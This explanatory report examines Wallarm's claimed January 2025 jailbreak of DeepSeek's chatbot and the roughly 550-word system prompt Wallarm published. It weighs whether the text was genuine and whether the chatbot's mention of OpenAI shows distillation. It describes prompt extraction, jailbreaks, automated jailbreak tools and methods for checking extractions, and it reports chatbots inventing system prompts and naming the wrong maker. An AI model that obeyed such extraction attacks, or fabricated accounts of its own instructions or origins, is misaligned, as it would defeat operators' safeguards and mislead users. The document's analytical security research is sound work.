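# Wallarm's claimed jailbreak of DeepSeek and the system prompt it published, January 2025

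## What did Wallarm say it had done, and what did it publish?

At the end of January 2025 Wallarm, an American computer security company, said it had bypassed the restrictions on the chatbot of the Chinese firm DeepSeek and extracted the hidden instructions that governed the chatbot's behaviour. *Analyzing DeepSeek's System Prompt*, a post on Wallarm's blog, reproduces the instructions in full, about 550 words of English. Wallarm also reported that the chatbot, once its restrictions were bypassed, had referred to OpenAI models in an answer about its own origins. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just accused DeepSeek of copying from it. Wallarm did not disclose its method and said that DeepSeek had since fixed the flaw.

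### The companies, the terms and the dates

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, in 2023, and the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns it. Few people outside the field knew of it before January 2025. On 15 January DeepSeek (2025) announced a free phone app, and by 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app on Apple's US App Store, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025).

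The chatbot ran on two large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. V3, from December 2024, is a general chat model. R1, released on 20 January 2025, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it gives its answer. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek explained*, users got V3 by default and R1 if they pressed a button. The name "DeepSeek" alone therefore does not identify which model answered a given question. Both models have open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published their parameters (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download and run. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and invited the public to "distill & commercialize freely".

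Kovacs, in *API Security Firm Wallarm Raises $55 Million*, describes Wallarm as a San Francisco company that sells protection for AI agents and for APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. Ivan Novikov, its chief executive and co-founder, spoke for the company about its DeepSeek work.

A *system prompt* is text that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to tell the model how to behave. The model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's messages, so only training, a further instruction or a filter stops the model from repeating it to a user. Getting the model to repeat it is called *prompt extraction*. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its makers trained or instructed it to refuse. Often that means giving instructions for making something dangerous, but in Wallarm's case it meant revealing the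 system prompt.

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Researchers at the network equipment maker Cisco describe it as a large "teacher" passing its problem-solving abilities to a smaller "student". The technique itself is legitimate, and DeepSeek released six small models distilled from R1 alongside R1. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models as the teacher without permission.

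Accounts of the episode usually place it in January, while SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Security* dates Wallarm's blog post to 1 February. Both dates are right, because Dark Reading covered the jailbreak before the post appeared. Nate Nelson's article there, *DeepSeek Jailbreak Reveals Its Entire System Prompt*, says DeepSeek made its debut "earlier this month", meaning January, and cites another company's findings from 31 January, so it must have come out that day. It also reports that DeepSeek had already fixed the problem. The jailbreak, the warning to DeepSeek and the fix (if Wallarm's account of it is correct) therefore took place in January.

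### From the refusal to the published text

Wallarm began its account with a user asking the chatbot outright for its system prompt. The chatbot declined, and Wallarm included a screenshot of the refusal. The company treated the refusal as ordinary good practice, since developers design chatbots to keep such text private.

Wallarm's researchers then used what they called a novel jailbreak. In the post, Wallarm explains how it worked only by saying that they "exploited bias-based AI response logic", a phrase that has no settled meaning in the field and does not identify a technique. Wallarm also surveys common families of jailbreak, but does not say that its own method belonged to any of them. Novikov gave Nelson slightly more detail, saying that the work "definitely required some coding" but was nothing like sending a virus. He said "we kind of convinced the model to respond" to prompts with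 certain biases, and that the model's internal controls then failed. Neither description is detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the attack.

The two accounts also give different reasons for the secrecy. In the post, Wallarm cites "responsible disclosure requirements", the custom of reporting a flaw privately to the maker and withholding the details while the maker fixes it. That reason would normally lapse, or at least weaken, once the flaw was fixed, and Wallarm said it had been. The reason in Nelson's article is that the same tricks might work on other companies' models, which would justify withholding the details for much longer. That worry is reasonable, but the secrecy means readers have had to take the central step of the work on trust.

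The post then says that the jailbroken chatbot "reveals references to OpenAI models", and includes a second screenshot in which the chatbot discusses what model it is based on. Wallarm blacked out the question. It was inconsistent about what the answer meant, writing that OpenAI's technology "may have played a role" but also calling the reply a "disclosed training lineage", as if it were established fact. Novikov was more careful when he spoke to Nelson. He said that nobody had retrained the model or poisoned its answers to get the remark, but that the jailbreak alone did not establish it as "ground truth".

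Wallarm then gave the text that it presented as DeepSeek's complete system prompt. The text first describes the model as "a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" and runs to about fifty short sentences in five paragraphs. Most are advice that would suit any chatbot, such as admitting uncertainty, keeping answers concise, using formatting where it helps, offering support to users in distress, not promoting illegal or harmful activities, and asking for clarification when a request is vague. A large share follow one pattern: if a user asks for a certain kind of help, the model should give it in a certain way.

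Wallarm drew up a list of eleven topics that it said the prompt defined:

- creative writing, stories and poems
- technical and academic queries
- recommendations
- tasks with multiple steps
- language tasks
- productivity and organisation
- comparisons and evaluations
- decision-making
- humour and entertainment
- coding and technical tasks
- historical or scientific topics

Wallarm wrote the headings to summarize the prompt, which has none of its own. All eleven come from the prompt's last two paragraphs. Wallarm called this a list of all the topics, but it omits several that the prompt treats in the same way, including education, data analysis, research and emotional support.

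Wallarm presented the text as a chance to examine DeepSeek's "privacy measures, data handling policies, and content moderation rules", but it contains little about any of them. Its only sentence on privacy is an instruction to the model not to store or use personal information beyond the conversation. This can affect what the model writes, but not what the company's servers store. On moderation, the text has only general warnings against harmful, illegal or misleading content.

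Wallarm had presented the chatbot's origins as something normally shielded from users, but one sentence in the text it published instructs the model to give accurate information about its training data, and another to explain its development or training in an accessible way. The text does not tell the model to hide its origins or to keep the text itself secret. If it was the whole system prompt, the refusal that Wallarm first met must have come from the model's training or from a separate filter. The text may not have been DeepSeek's system prompt at all, because DeepSeek stated in its notes on R1 that its website and app use no system prompts.

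### The comparison with OpenAI's prompt

Wallarm wanted to compare the text with OpenAI's equivalent without jailbreaking OpenAI's model. It gave the DeepSeek text to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, and asked for a comparison with GPT-4o's own instructions. The answer rated DeepSeek's prompt worse under every heading. According to its conclusion, DeepSeek's prompt "emphasizes neutrality to the point of censorship", while OpenAI's leaves room for critical thinking and open debate.

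Anyone can check half of this, because Wallarm printed the DeepSeek text in the same post.

| Heading | GPT-4o on OpenAI's prompt | GPT-4o on DeepSeek's prompt | The text Wallarm published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Encourages fact-based discussion | Likely to refuse more queries and avoid controversy | "When discussing controversial topics, remain neutral and fact-based" |
| Ethics and safety | Prevents harm but allows discussion of complex topics | "Strict neutrality and censorship", above all on politics | Avoid harmful content; be "cautious and respectful" on sensitive topics |
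| Adapting to users | "Adjusts responses to fit user tone and needs" | "Controlled discourse" that may limit open-ended discussion | "Adapt to the user's tone and needs" |
| Privacy and limits | Does not store user data; explains limitations transparently | Avoids discussing data use, "likely aligned with China's AI governance" | Do not keep personal information; explain limitations "honestly and transparently" |
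| Creative work | Encourages creativity and humour | Likely more structured and restrictive | Write "engaging and original content"; adapt humour to the user |

The published text does not support GPT-4o's comparison. It does not mention China, the Communist Party, Taiwan, Tiananmen or any other political subject, and it forbids no topic by name. Its instructions include balance and neutrality when a user wants an opinion, so "neutral" is a fair description, but nothing in it supports "censorship". In several rows, GPT-4o credited OpenAI with a quality that appears in the DeepSeek instructions in nearly the same words. GPT-4o's repeated use of "likely" is another reason to doubt the comparison, because it had the text and did not need to guess.

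GPT-4o's output looks like DeepSeek's general reputation presented as a reading of a document. That reputation had some basis. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, relayed the Guardian's finding that the chatbot changed the subject when a user asked what had happened at Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. But if the published text was the chatbot's only instructions, that behaviour came from somewhere else, and it cannot count as something Wallarm found in the prompt.

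Readers cannot check the OpenAI half of the comparison, because Wallarm did not publish GPT-4o's instructions. Nothing in the post shows that GPT-4o described those instructions correctly, or that it based its description on them at all.

Wallarm warned that the comparison was "not entirely neutral", because OpenAI's own model had written it and might favour OpenAI's approach. It presented the result as a "subjective, model-driven evaluation" rather than an audit. The warning is to Wallarm's credit, but it covers only bias, and GPT-4o had also misreported the text. Nelson and SecurityWeek both quoted the comparison's conclusions without the warning.

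The post ends with an offer of a free "AI Jailbreak Test" to companies that run AI agents or AI-powered APIs. Security firms ordinarily promote their services alongside their findings, and plenty of sound research is published this way, but the post is partly marketing and omits details that a research report would have included. Wallarm refers only to "DeepSeek", without specifying V3 or R1. It describes its method as capable of "partial or complete" extraction, but does not say how many attempts it made or whether the same text came back each time. The researchers' question is blacked out, so a reader cannot tell whether the chatbot brought up OpenAI unprompted or the researchers mentioned it first.

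### The disclosure and the fix

Wallarm wrote one sentence about the fix, saying that its researchers had informed DeepSeek of the jailbreak and the captured prompt, "which they have now fixed". It did not say when its researchers informed DeepSeek, quote a reply or describe the fix. Nelson and SecurityWeek repeated the claim without citing DeepSeek as a source.

DeepSeek has made no known public statement about Wallarm's report, but it did respond to a different one. In March 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for reports of software flaws, notified DeepSeek of a jailbreak that another researcher had found to work on several companies' chatbots. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) includes DeepSeek's reply of 27 March, in which the company wrote that the "system prompt" in the example was a hallucination, meaning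 a fluent statement with no basis in fact or in the text the model was given, and that no real information had leaked. Because the reply concerned a different attack, it does not establish DeepSeek's view of the text Wallarm published.

If DeepSeek did fix something, it could have changed the model or anything around it, because it runs the chatbot on its own servers. It could have rewritten or removed the system prompt, added an instruction not to repeat it, blocked incoming messages that resembled a known attack, or stopped answers that contained the protected text. It could also have retrained or replaced the model. Any of these changes would have reached every user of the website and app at once, and most would have left no trace visible from outside. None would show that the text Wallarm captured was genuine, since a filter can block an invented prompt as easily as a real one. Such fixes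 also tend to be partial. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers against current safeguards at around half, given ten attempts.

Once someone has downloaded the weights of V3 or R1, DeepSeek cannot alter that copy, recall it or put a filter in front of it. Whoever runs the copy writes the system prompt or does without one, so it contains no secret DeepSeek prompt to steal. But if the weakness that Wallarm exploited lay in the model's training rather than the software around it, every existing copy still has it. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that users of the open model can change its safety mechanisms themselves, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary for anyone willing to do the work. Because the method was still secret, outsiders could not test it on the repaired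 service or the downloaded weights.

Fixing one jailbreak did not make the model robust. In a test published on 31 January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program on R1 with 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and R1 blocked none of them. According to SecurityWeek, the same attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models tested, so R1 did worst, but most of the others also did badly.

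## Was the published text really DeepSeek's system prompt?

If Wallarm was attacking R1, the published text was probably not DeepSeek's system prompt, because DeepSeek has said that its chatbot ran R1 without one. If Wallarm was attacking V3, the question is open, although the text reads more like something a model made up than like the very short prompts DeepSeek later published.

### Why a chatbot might invent its instructions

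A language model answers a request for its system prompt by producing text that is likely to come next. If the conversation begins with a system prompt, the most likely answer is often a copy of it. If there is no system prompt, the model can still write a plausible one, because the web pages it learned from contain many prompts. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) used two public collections in their experiments, one of 153 prompts that give a chatbot a role, such as food critic, and one of about 54,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They also point out that models can write prompts about as well as people can. A reader therefore can't tell from how convincing a text looks whether the model copied it or made it up.

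Jailbreaks make the problem worse because they are designed to get past refusals. A chatbot with no system prompt should say so, but that answer looks much like a refusal. An attack that extracts a real prompt from one model may therefore push a model that has none into making one up. DeepSeek's initial refusal of Wallarm's request does not show that it had a prompt to hide, since a model can refuse such requests whether or not it has one.

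### Checking an extraction

Zhang and colleagues began with prompts they had chosen themselves, so they could compare each extraction with the original. They counted an extraction as exact if it contained every sentence of the original word for word. They also used a looser standard that allowed for small slips, counting an extraction as a success if at least 90% of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) appeared in it in the same order, even with other text between them.

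Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually has no copy of the real prompt to check an extraction against, so the researchers tested whether agreement between attempts could serve as the check. They put many differently worded requests to the same chatbot, starting a fresh conversation each time, because a real prompt stays the same while invented ones tend to vary. They then trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions to compare each attempt with the others and estimate how much of the true prompt it contained. Extractions that scored 90% or more were correct more than nine times in ten on most of the models they reported, and about eight times in ten on Alpaca-7B, a small model.

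But every chatbot in those controlled experiments had a prompt. The researchers did not test their method on a chatbot without one, and in that case agreement between answers is weaker evidence. The same training makes the same words likely on every attempt, so a model can repeat the same invention. Operators also choose a "temperature", which controls how often the model departs from its most likely words. DeepSeek says it uses 0.6 for R1 on its website and app, while many programmers leave the setting at 1.0. A lower temperature makes a model's answers more alike, whether it is copying or inventing.

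A better check is to compare the extracted text with a copy of the prompt from another source. Zhang and colleagues could do this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet because a version of its system prompt was public. Their extractions in several languages agreed with one another and were close to the public version, but all lacked the same three sentences and had the same extra one. The public version dated from 4 March 2024 and the extraction from 13 March, and the researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in between. When the two texts come from different dates, a mismatch is therefore poor evidence that the model made up its version, and this problem also arises with DeepSeek.

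The Claude extraction was also credible because it gave the correct date and day of the week. No model can learn today's date from its training, so it must have copied the date from text it was given. This is stronger evidence than any number of general similarities, because the model could not have guessed the date.

Wallarm reported neither kind of check. It calls the text "full" but gives no reason to think it is complete. A model could also have guessed every detail in the text, which has no date, product name, version number or list of tools. The text mentions the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, but does not say what that date is.

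### Signs of invention in the text

The first line of Wallarm's text, which calls the model "a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant", closely matches the start of the default system prompt Meta published in 2023 with Llama 2, an open-weight chat model. Developers copied Meta's prompt into many tutorials and example programs, so the training data of any model trained on the web since then likely contains many copies of it. Meta's prompt is far shorter than Wallarm's text, and the resemblance is strongest in the first line.

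The rest is oddly regular. Each of the last three paragraphs has exactly ten sentences, and each of the last four ends with a general exhortation beginning with "Always", such as "Always aim to build trust and provide value in every interaction". The text covers coding, creative writing, the model's limitations and users in distress twice each, in slightly different words and with no sign that the second instruction adds to the first. A model that has settled into a pattern tends to write like this. One of the coding instructions requires the model to test its solutions before sharing them, but the text mentions no means of running code.

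None of this is conclusive. Companies borrow wording from one another, and DeepSeek's engineers could have started from Meta's prompt as easily as a model could have recalled it. DeepSeek's official prompt of March 2025 opens in almost the same way as the public Claude prompt, with the assistant's name, its maker and the date, yet nobody doubts that it is real. An engineer might also have asked a chatbot to write the system prompt, so the text could be both machine-written and genuine, though the engineer would normally have added the product's name.

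### DeepSeek's own account of its prompts

On 14 February 2025, about two weeks after Wallarm's report, DeepSeek posted its recommended settings for R1 on X. The first was "No system prompt". The date comes from the time encoded in the post's identification number, which appears in *DeepSeek官方刚在X上分享了DeepSeek-R1最佳实践*, a thread on a Chinese forum for users of the Emacs text editor. Gold reproduces the post in *Best Experience with Recommended Settings for DeepSeek-R1* and lists a news report on it from the same day.

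The post linked to a change in R1's documentation, where DeepSeek wrote of its official website and app that "we don't use system prompts". DeepSeek did add hidden text around the user's message there, using one template for uploaded files and another for web searches. The search template, an example of how the company writes instructions, gives the date, sets an exact format for citations, asks the model to keep lists to ten points, and comes in Chinese and English versions to suit the language of the query. Wallarm's text resembles it very little, and its only advice on citations is to "cite sources when possible". Wallarm therefore probably did not capture the search template and mistake it for a system prompt.

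DeepSeek also advised anyone running R1 to avoid adding a system prompt and to put all instructions in the user's message, as one of several steps needed to get the expected performance. It dropped that advice with the R1 update of May 2025. DeepSeek's model card (the page describing the release), reproduced in NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), lists "System prompt is supported now" among the changes from earlier versions. If the chatbot had been running the January version of R1 with Wallarm's 550 words as its system prompt, DeepSeek would have been ignoring its own advice on its most visible product.

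For V3, the earliest official prompt in these documents dates from March 2025, when DeepSeek released an update to the model. The card for that update, available as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3-0324*, gives the system prompt for the website and app as two short Chinese sentences, with the date filled in. In English, the example reads: "The assistant is DeepSeek Chat, created by DeepSeek. Today is Monday, 24 March." The R1 card from May has the same two sentences with R1's name and a new date. (The May example calls 28 May 2025 a Monday, when it was a Wednesday, so somebody probably typed it by hand. The cards are DeepSeek's description of its prompts, and no substitute for a record from its servers.)

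Wallarm's text is in English and about forty times as long as the translated V3 prompt. It omits the assistant's name, its maker and the date, which are all that the official prompts contain. Since the official prompts have no rules of conduct, DeepSeek was evidently relying on training to shape the chatbot's behavior by March 2025. This makes it less likely that the company had used fifty sentences of general advice for that purpose two months earlier.

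### Another supposed leak, and DeepSeek's reply to CERT

Another English text, quite different from Wallarm's, circulated as a DeepSeek prompt. It appears on a page titled *DeepSeek-R1 System Prompt*, which has no date and doesn't say where the text came from. The text names the model and its maker, requires compliance with Chinese law and political neutrality "according to company guidelines", and includes instructions for marking off the model's reasoning from its answer. It gives the knowledge cutoff as December 2023, but its last line contradicts this with a placeholder that would insert the current date as the cutoff.

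The two texts share little beyond common advice such as admitting uncertainty, protecting privacy and using formatting. They cannot both be the complete prompt for the same model at the same time. If R1 ran without a system prompt in January, as DeepSeek's February documentation suggests, then the rival text was not R1's prompt at that time, despite its title. The rival text names the company and contains the references to China that many readers would have expected. These details make it look more authentic than Wallarm's, but they were widely known, so a model or a person inventing a DeepSeek prompt could have supplied them.

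DeepSeek said in a March 2025 reply to the CERT Coordination Center that its chatbot had invented a system prompt at least once when jailbroken. The center published the reply on 25 April in a notice about two jailbreaks that David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had reported. The notice does not mention Wallarm.

The reply is still some evidence about the chatbot. DeepSeek dismissed the supposed "internal parameters" in the example in the same way, and classed the attack as an ordinary jailbreak. A company has an obvious interest in denying a leak, but DeepSeek had just published the real V3 prompt, so it had little left to protect, and anyone with the reported example could compare the two.

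### The case for Wallarm's text

All of these documents are later than the fix that Wallarm reported. If DeepSeek did have a long English system prompt in January and deleted it in response to Wallarm's warning, its February statement that it used no system prompts would have been true but would not be evidence about January. A company can change a system prompt in minutes and, as the Claude example suggests, without telling anyone. This explanation is rather strained for R1, given DeepSeek's advice that the model worked best without a system prompt, but much less so for V3.

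The February statement may not have covered V3. Read literally, it applies to the whole website and app, but it appears in R1's documentation, beside a temperature of 0.6 for the website and app. In the V3 card that Hugging Face reproduces, DeepSeek lists a temperature of 0.3 for the same website and app. DeepSeek evidently described the chatbot's settings separately for each model, so "we don't use system prompts" probably referred to R1 alone. Wallarm's researchers may well have been talking to V3, since it was the default. The March card does not give the date DeepSeek adopted its two-sentence prompt for V3, so V3 could have had a different one in January.

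Wallarm's text could be genuine even though it is in English. DeepSeek's later model cards give only a Chinese system prompt, but the company kept an English version of its search template for English queries and could have done the same with its system prompt.

The fix that Wallarm reported is weak evidence that the published text was real, because DeepSeek could have blocked the attack even if no real prompt had leaked. In its reply to the CERT Coordination Center, DeepSeek denied a leak but promised to keep improving the model's protections.

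DeepSeek could settle the matter by releasing the complete input that the model received in any one conversation in the last days of January 2025, if the company kept that record. Wallarm could also gather evidence without DeepSeek's help. The January versions of V3 and R1 have open weights, so Wallarm could run its attack on copies of them with no system prompt. If the copies produced the same paragraphs, the text came from the model's training. If they did not, and Wallarm also published transcripts in which the live chatbot had given the same text on different days and to different accounts, the text would be much harder to dismiss.

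Other researchers could support Wallarm's claim without knowing its secret method, because a real prompt is the same text whichever attack extracts it. They would need a matching extraction made before the fix by someone who had not seen Wallarm's post. A match from a later model would be weak evidence, because the text has been on the public web since the beginning of February 2025, and a model trained on pages collected after that date could have learned it there.

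## Does the chatbot's mention of OpenAI show how it was trained?

The chatbot's mention of OpenAI is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained it. Novikov was right to tell Nelson that the jailbreak did not make the remark "ground truth", and the same caution applies to chatbots that have not been jailbroken. A language model cannot look up how it was trained, and many models name the wrong company when users ask who made them.

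### Where a model's answer about itself comes from

Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of text, and the finished model keeps no list of those texts or their sources. If a user asks who built it, it produces likely words, as it does for any other question. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, studied what they call identity confusion, in which a model falsely presents itself as another company's model. They argue that a model does not "know" what it is unless its developers teach it, and that an untaught model draws on web text full of references to other models.

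Developers usually add training examples that give the right answer to questions about who made the chatbot. The Chinese company iFlytek drew criticism when its Spark model appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. The company denied repackaging ChatGPT and blamed overlapping training data. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same stock reply naming iFlytek. The reply was correct, but it would have been the same whatever other data Spark had been trained on.

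A model can also learn from OpenAI's outputs and still name its own maker. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Phi-4, which they describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT. It mostly answered that Microsoft had developed it, sometimes together with OpenAI, and the researchers concluded that Microsoft had curated the relevant training data. Models can also misidentify themselves in unexpected ways. Li and colleagues collected reports of GPT-4 identifying itself as GPT-3, and of Google's Gemini-Pro claiming, in Chinese, to be Baidu's Wenxin.

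A system prompt can also supply the right name, but the text Wallarm published contains no name, so it would not have done so even if genuine.

### Distillation, the web and the question

If DeepSeek had deliberately distilled OpenAI's models, some of the answers it collected would have mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT, and V3 or R1 could have learned to repeat those names. A careful company would have deleted such lines before training.

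A model can pick up the same remark from web pages, without any contact between DeepSeek and OpenAI. People have been posting ChatGPT's answers on forums, blogs and code sites since late 2022. A company that collects web pages for training also collects those answers, including some that name OpenAI as the assistant's maker. A model trained on them may learn to answer the same way.

The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. Li and colleagues cite a case in which a user asked Google's Bard, in Chinese, whether Baidu had developed it, and Bard said yes. Jailbreaks add to the risk because many ask the model to play a role. Wallarm blacked out its question, so readers cannot rule out that the wording led the chatbot to mention OpenAI.

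Lee and colleagues tried to measure how much the wording matters. They used GPTFuzz, a program that repeatedly rewrites jailbreak prompts and keeps the successful ones, to question eight chatbots about their developers, partners and location. V3 falsely identified itself as another known model or company's product in 25% of attempts, and R1 did so in 29%. When the researchers counted only the cases where the answer contained identity-related keywords and the prompt did not, the figures fell to 7% for V3 and 5% for R1. Most of the false claims had therefore followed prompts that already contained such words. The stricter count probably excludes some genuine errors too, since a prompt can contain a keyword without causing the answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some of their jailbreak templates relied on role-play or strong hints.

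Leading questions do not fully explain the chatbot's mention of OpenAI. In December 2024, within days of V3's release, users reported that the model called itself ChatGPT in answer to ordinary questions, with no jailbreak. It probably had this tendency before Wallarm's researchers tested it. But we cannot tell from those reports whether the cause was distillation or web contamination, because both would produce the same behavior.

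### How often models name the wrong maker

Li and colleagues asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, stopping as soon as a model showed any confusion. Seven models (25.93%) did. The most common error was naming the wrong creator. The DeepSeek model on their list had 236 billion parameters, so it was an earlier model than V3, which has 671 billion.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer. Five of the 11 named OpenAI, the most common wrong answer. The two studies' overall rates are almost the same, but this is partly a coincidence, because Li and colleagues also counted other kinds of confusion, such as a false description of the model's purpose or background.

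A comparison within model families suggests that the habit comes from the first long phase of training, on a mass of text. Lee and colleagues questioned "base" models, which have been through only that phase, and "instruct" versions, which developers have trained further to behave as assistants. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B claimed a false identity in about 21% of attempts, and the instruct version did so in 0.1%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell from 29% in the base version to 8% in the instruct version.

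Lee and colleagues take the higher rates as a sign of more distillation in base models. A simpler explanation is that nobody had yet trained the base models to give their own names. The researchers also say elsewhere in the paper that other models' outputs on the public web are a likely cause. V3's rate of 25% was high for a finished chatbot and close to the base models' rates, but that may mean only that DeepSeek made little effort to train V3 to give its own name.

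### Comparing answers instead of asking

Researchers can also compare two models' answers to ordinary questions, without relying on either model's description of itself. Li and colleagues compared the confused models they could test with the models those models had named, measuring how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Two versions of GPT-2 were very similar, while the confused models differed markedly from the ones they had named. The researchers concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not copying.

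The test can rule out a relabelled copy, which would answer nearly the same way as the original, but it can't rule out training on some of another model's outputs. A company could mix ChatGPT's answers into a much larger body of its own data and get a model with different grammatical patterns whose answers still identified it as ChatGPT. The measure was also unstable, since the DeepSeek model and 01.AI's Yi-34B looked similar on one set of questions and different on another.

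Li and colleagues also assumed that developers were acting in good faith, which excluded cases such as a developer using another provider's model and falsely claiming to own it. Whether DeepSeek acted in good faith is the point in dispute. "Hallucination" also doesn't explain why OpenAI's name comes up so often. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's outputs, and writing about them, are so common in training data. If so, hallucination and web contamination are parts of the same explanation.

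Lee and colleagues compared models' answers with GPT-4o's more directly. They gave a range of models the same prompts in general reasoning, mathematics and everyday chat. A language model then rated each answer's similarity to GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, from 1 (least similar) to 5 (most similar). They also used a simpler measure, the overlap in pairs of adjacent words.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o (1 to 5) | Word-pair overlap |
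|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, earlier version | 4.240 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.720 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |

V3 had a slightly higher similarity score than Phi-4, a model known to have learned from GPT. This is better evidence of OpenAI's influence than anything the chatbot wrote about itself. But V3's word-pair overlap was far below Phi-4's and barely above that of Llama, which had the lowest similarity score. On the mathematics problems alone, V3 and Claude had nearly identical scores (4.130 and 4.114).

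The results for reasoning models are even harder to interpret. On mathematics, R1 scored 4.679 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, higher than a later version of OpenAI's own o1, which scored 4.498. But Lee and colleagues also compared R1 with the six small models that DeepSeek openly distilled from it, and those resembled R1 much less, scoring only between 3.2 and 3.8. The score must therefore depend heavily on something other than distillation. Ability is one candidate, since two strong models that solve the same problem correctly and set out the steps clearly will tend to look alike.

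The researchers showed that imitation raises the score by training a small Qwen model on their own evaluation data. Its similarity score on the general reasoning prompts rose from 3.554 after one pass through the data to 4.222 after three. But a model that had absorbed thousands of ChatGPT's answers from the web would also come to resemble ChatGPT, so this result does not show that a high score requires deliberate imitation.

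### DeepSeek's account of its training data

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek's most detailed account of how it trained R1. Nature published the paper that September after peer review. In the supplement, DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base, the base model underlying both V3 and R1, only on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data (text generated by models). It concedes that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It adds that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown", the final part of the base model's training.

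If that is true, web contamination is enough to explain the remark. That explanation is also convenient for DeepSeek. The company has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check how many such pages the data included or whether anyone chose them on purpose.

DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure but said other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's method did not need OpenAI's examples.

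The paper gives some support to this view. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from V3-Base by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded the model for correct final answers without showing it any worked reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But this evidence concerns how R1 learned to reason, and a mistaken claim about who made the chatbot is more likely to come from the web text used to train the base model or from the examples that taught it to converse.

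DeepSeek says much less about those conversational examples. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes turning V3-Base into a chatbot with 1.5 million examples. An internal version of R1 generated the material on mathematics, code and logic. DeepSeek's previous chat model, V2.5, wrote the answers for the rest, such as creative writing and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. The passage does not explain what V2.5 was trained on. If DeepSeek trained V2.5 on ChatGPT's answers, V3 could have learned from them indirectly, even if everything the company says about V3-Base is true.

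R1's later training leaves similar gaps:

- **Opening examples.** Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and DeepSeek then had "an LLM" rewrite more in the same way. The supplement does not name that model at this point, although it names V3 as the one that refined the reasoning and summaries.
- **Supervised examples.** DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 came from a partly trained R1. The other 200,000 included material reused from V3's chat training, in categories such as "self-cognition". If that term means questions about the model itself, R1 probably inherited some of V3's answers about its identity.
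- **Reward models.** These are models that score answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained them on ranked responses from other models, which it does not identify.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores DeepSeek zero on disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because the company does not fully explain what it added between V3 and R1. The report does credit the company for describing the sources of synthetic data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* also objects to the Nature paper's "opaque training data disclosure".

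### How far the remark should move a reader

An invented example shows how much depends on how often undistilled models make the same remark. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. Suppose also that a distilled model would mention OpenAI in this way 90% of the time, and an undistilled one 26% of the time, a figure borrowed from Li and colleagues. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of distillation after the remark:

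(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.26) ≈ 0.78

If 90 of 100 distilled models and 26 of 100 undistilled ones made the remark, 90 of those 116 models would be distilled. The remark would therefore raise the probability of distillation from 50% to about 78%.

If persistent questioning raised the rate for undistilled models from 26% to 60%, while the rate for distilled models stayed at 90%, the probability of distillation would rise only to 60%. A 60% rate for undistilled models is plausible. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B claimed a false identity in about 8% of jailbreak attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one false claim in 11 attempts would be about 61%. Wallarm did not report how many times its researchers asked.

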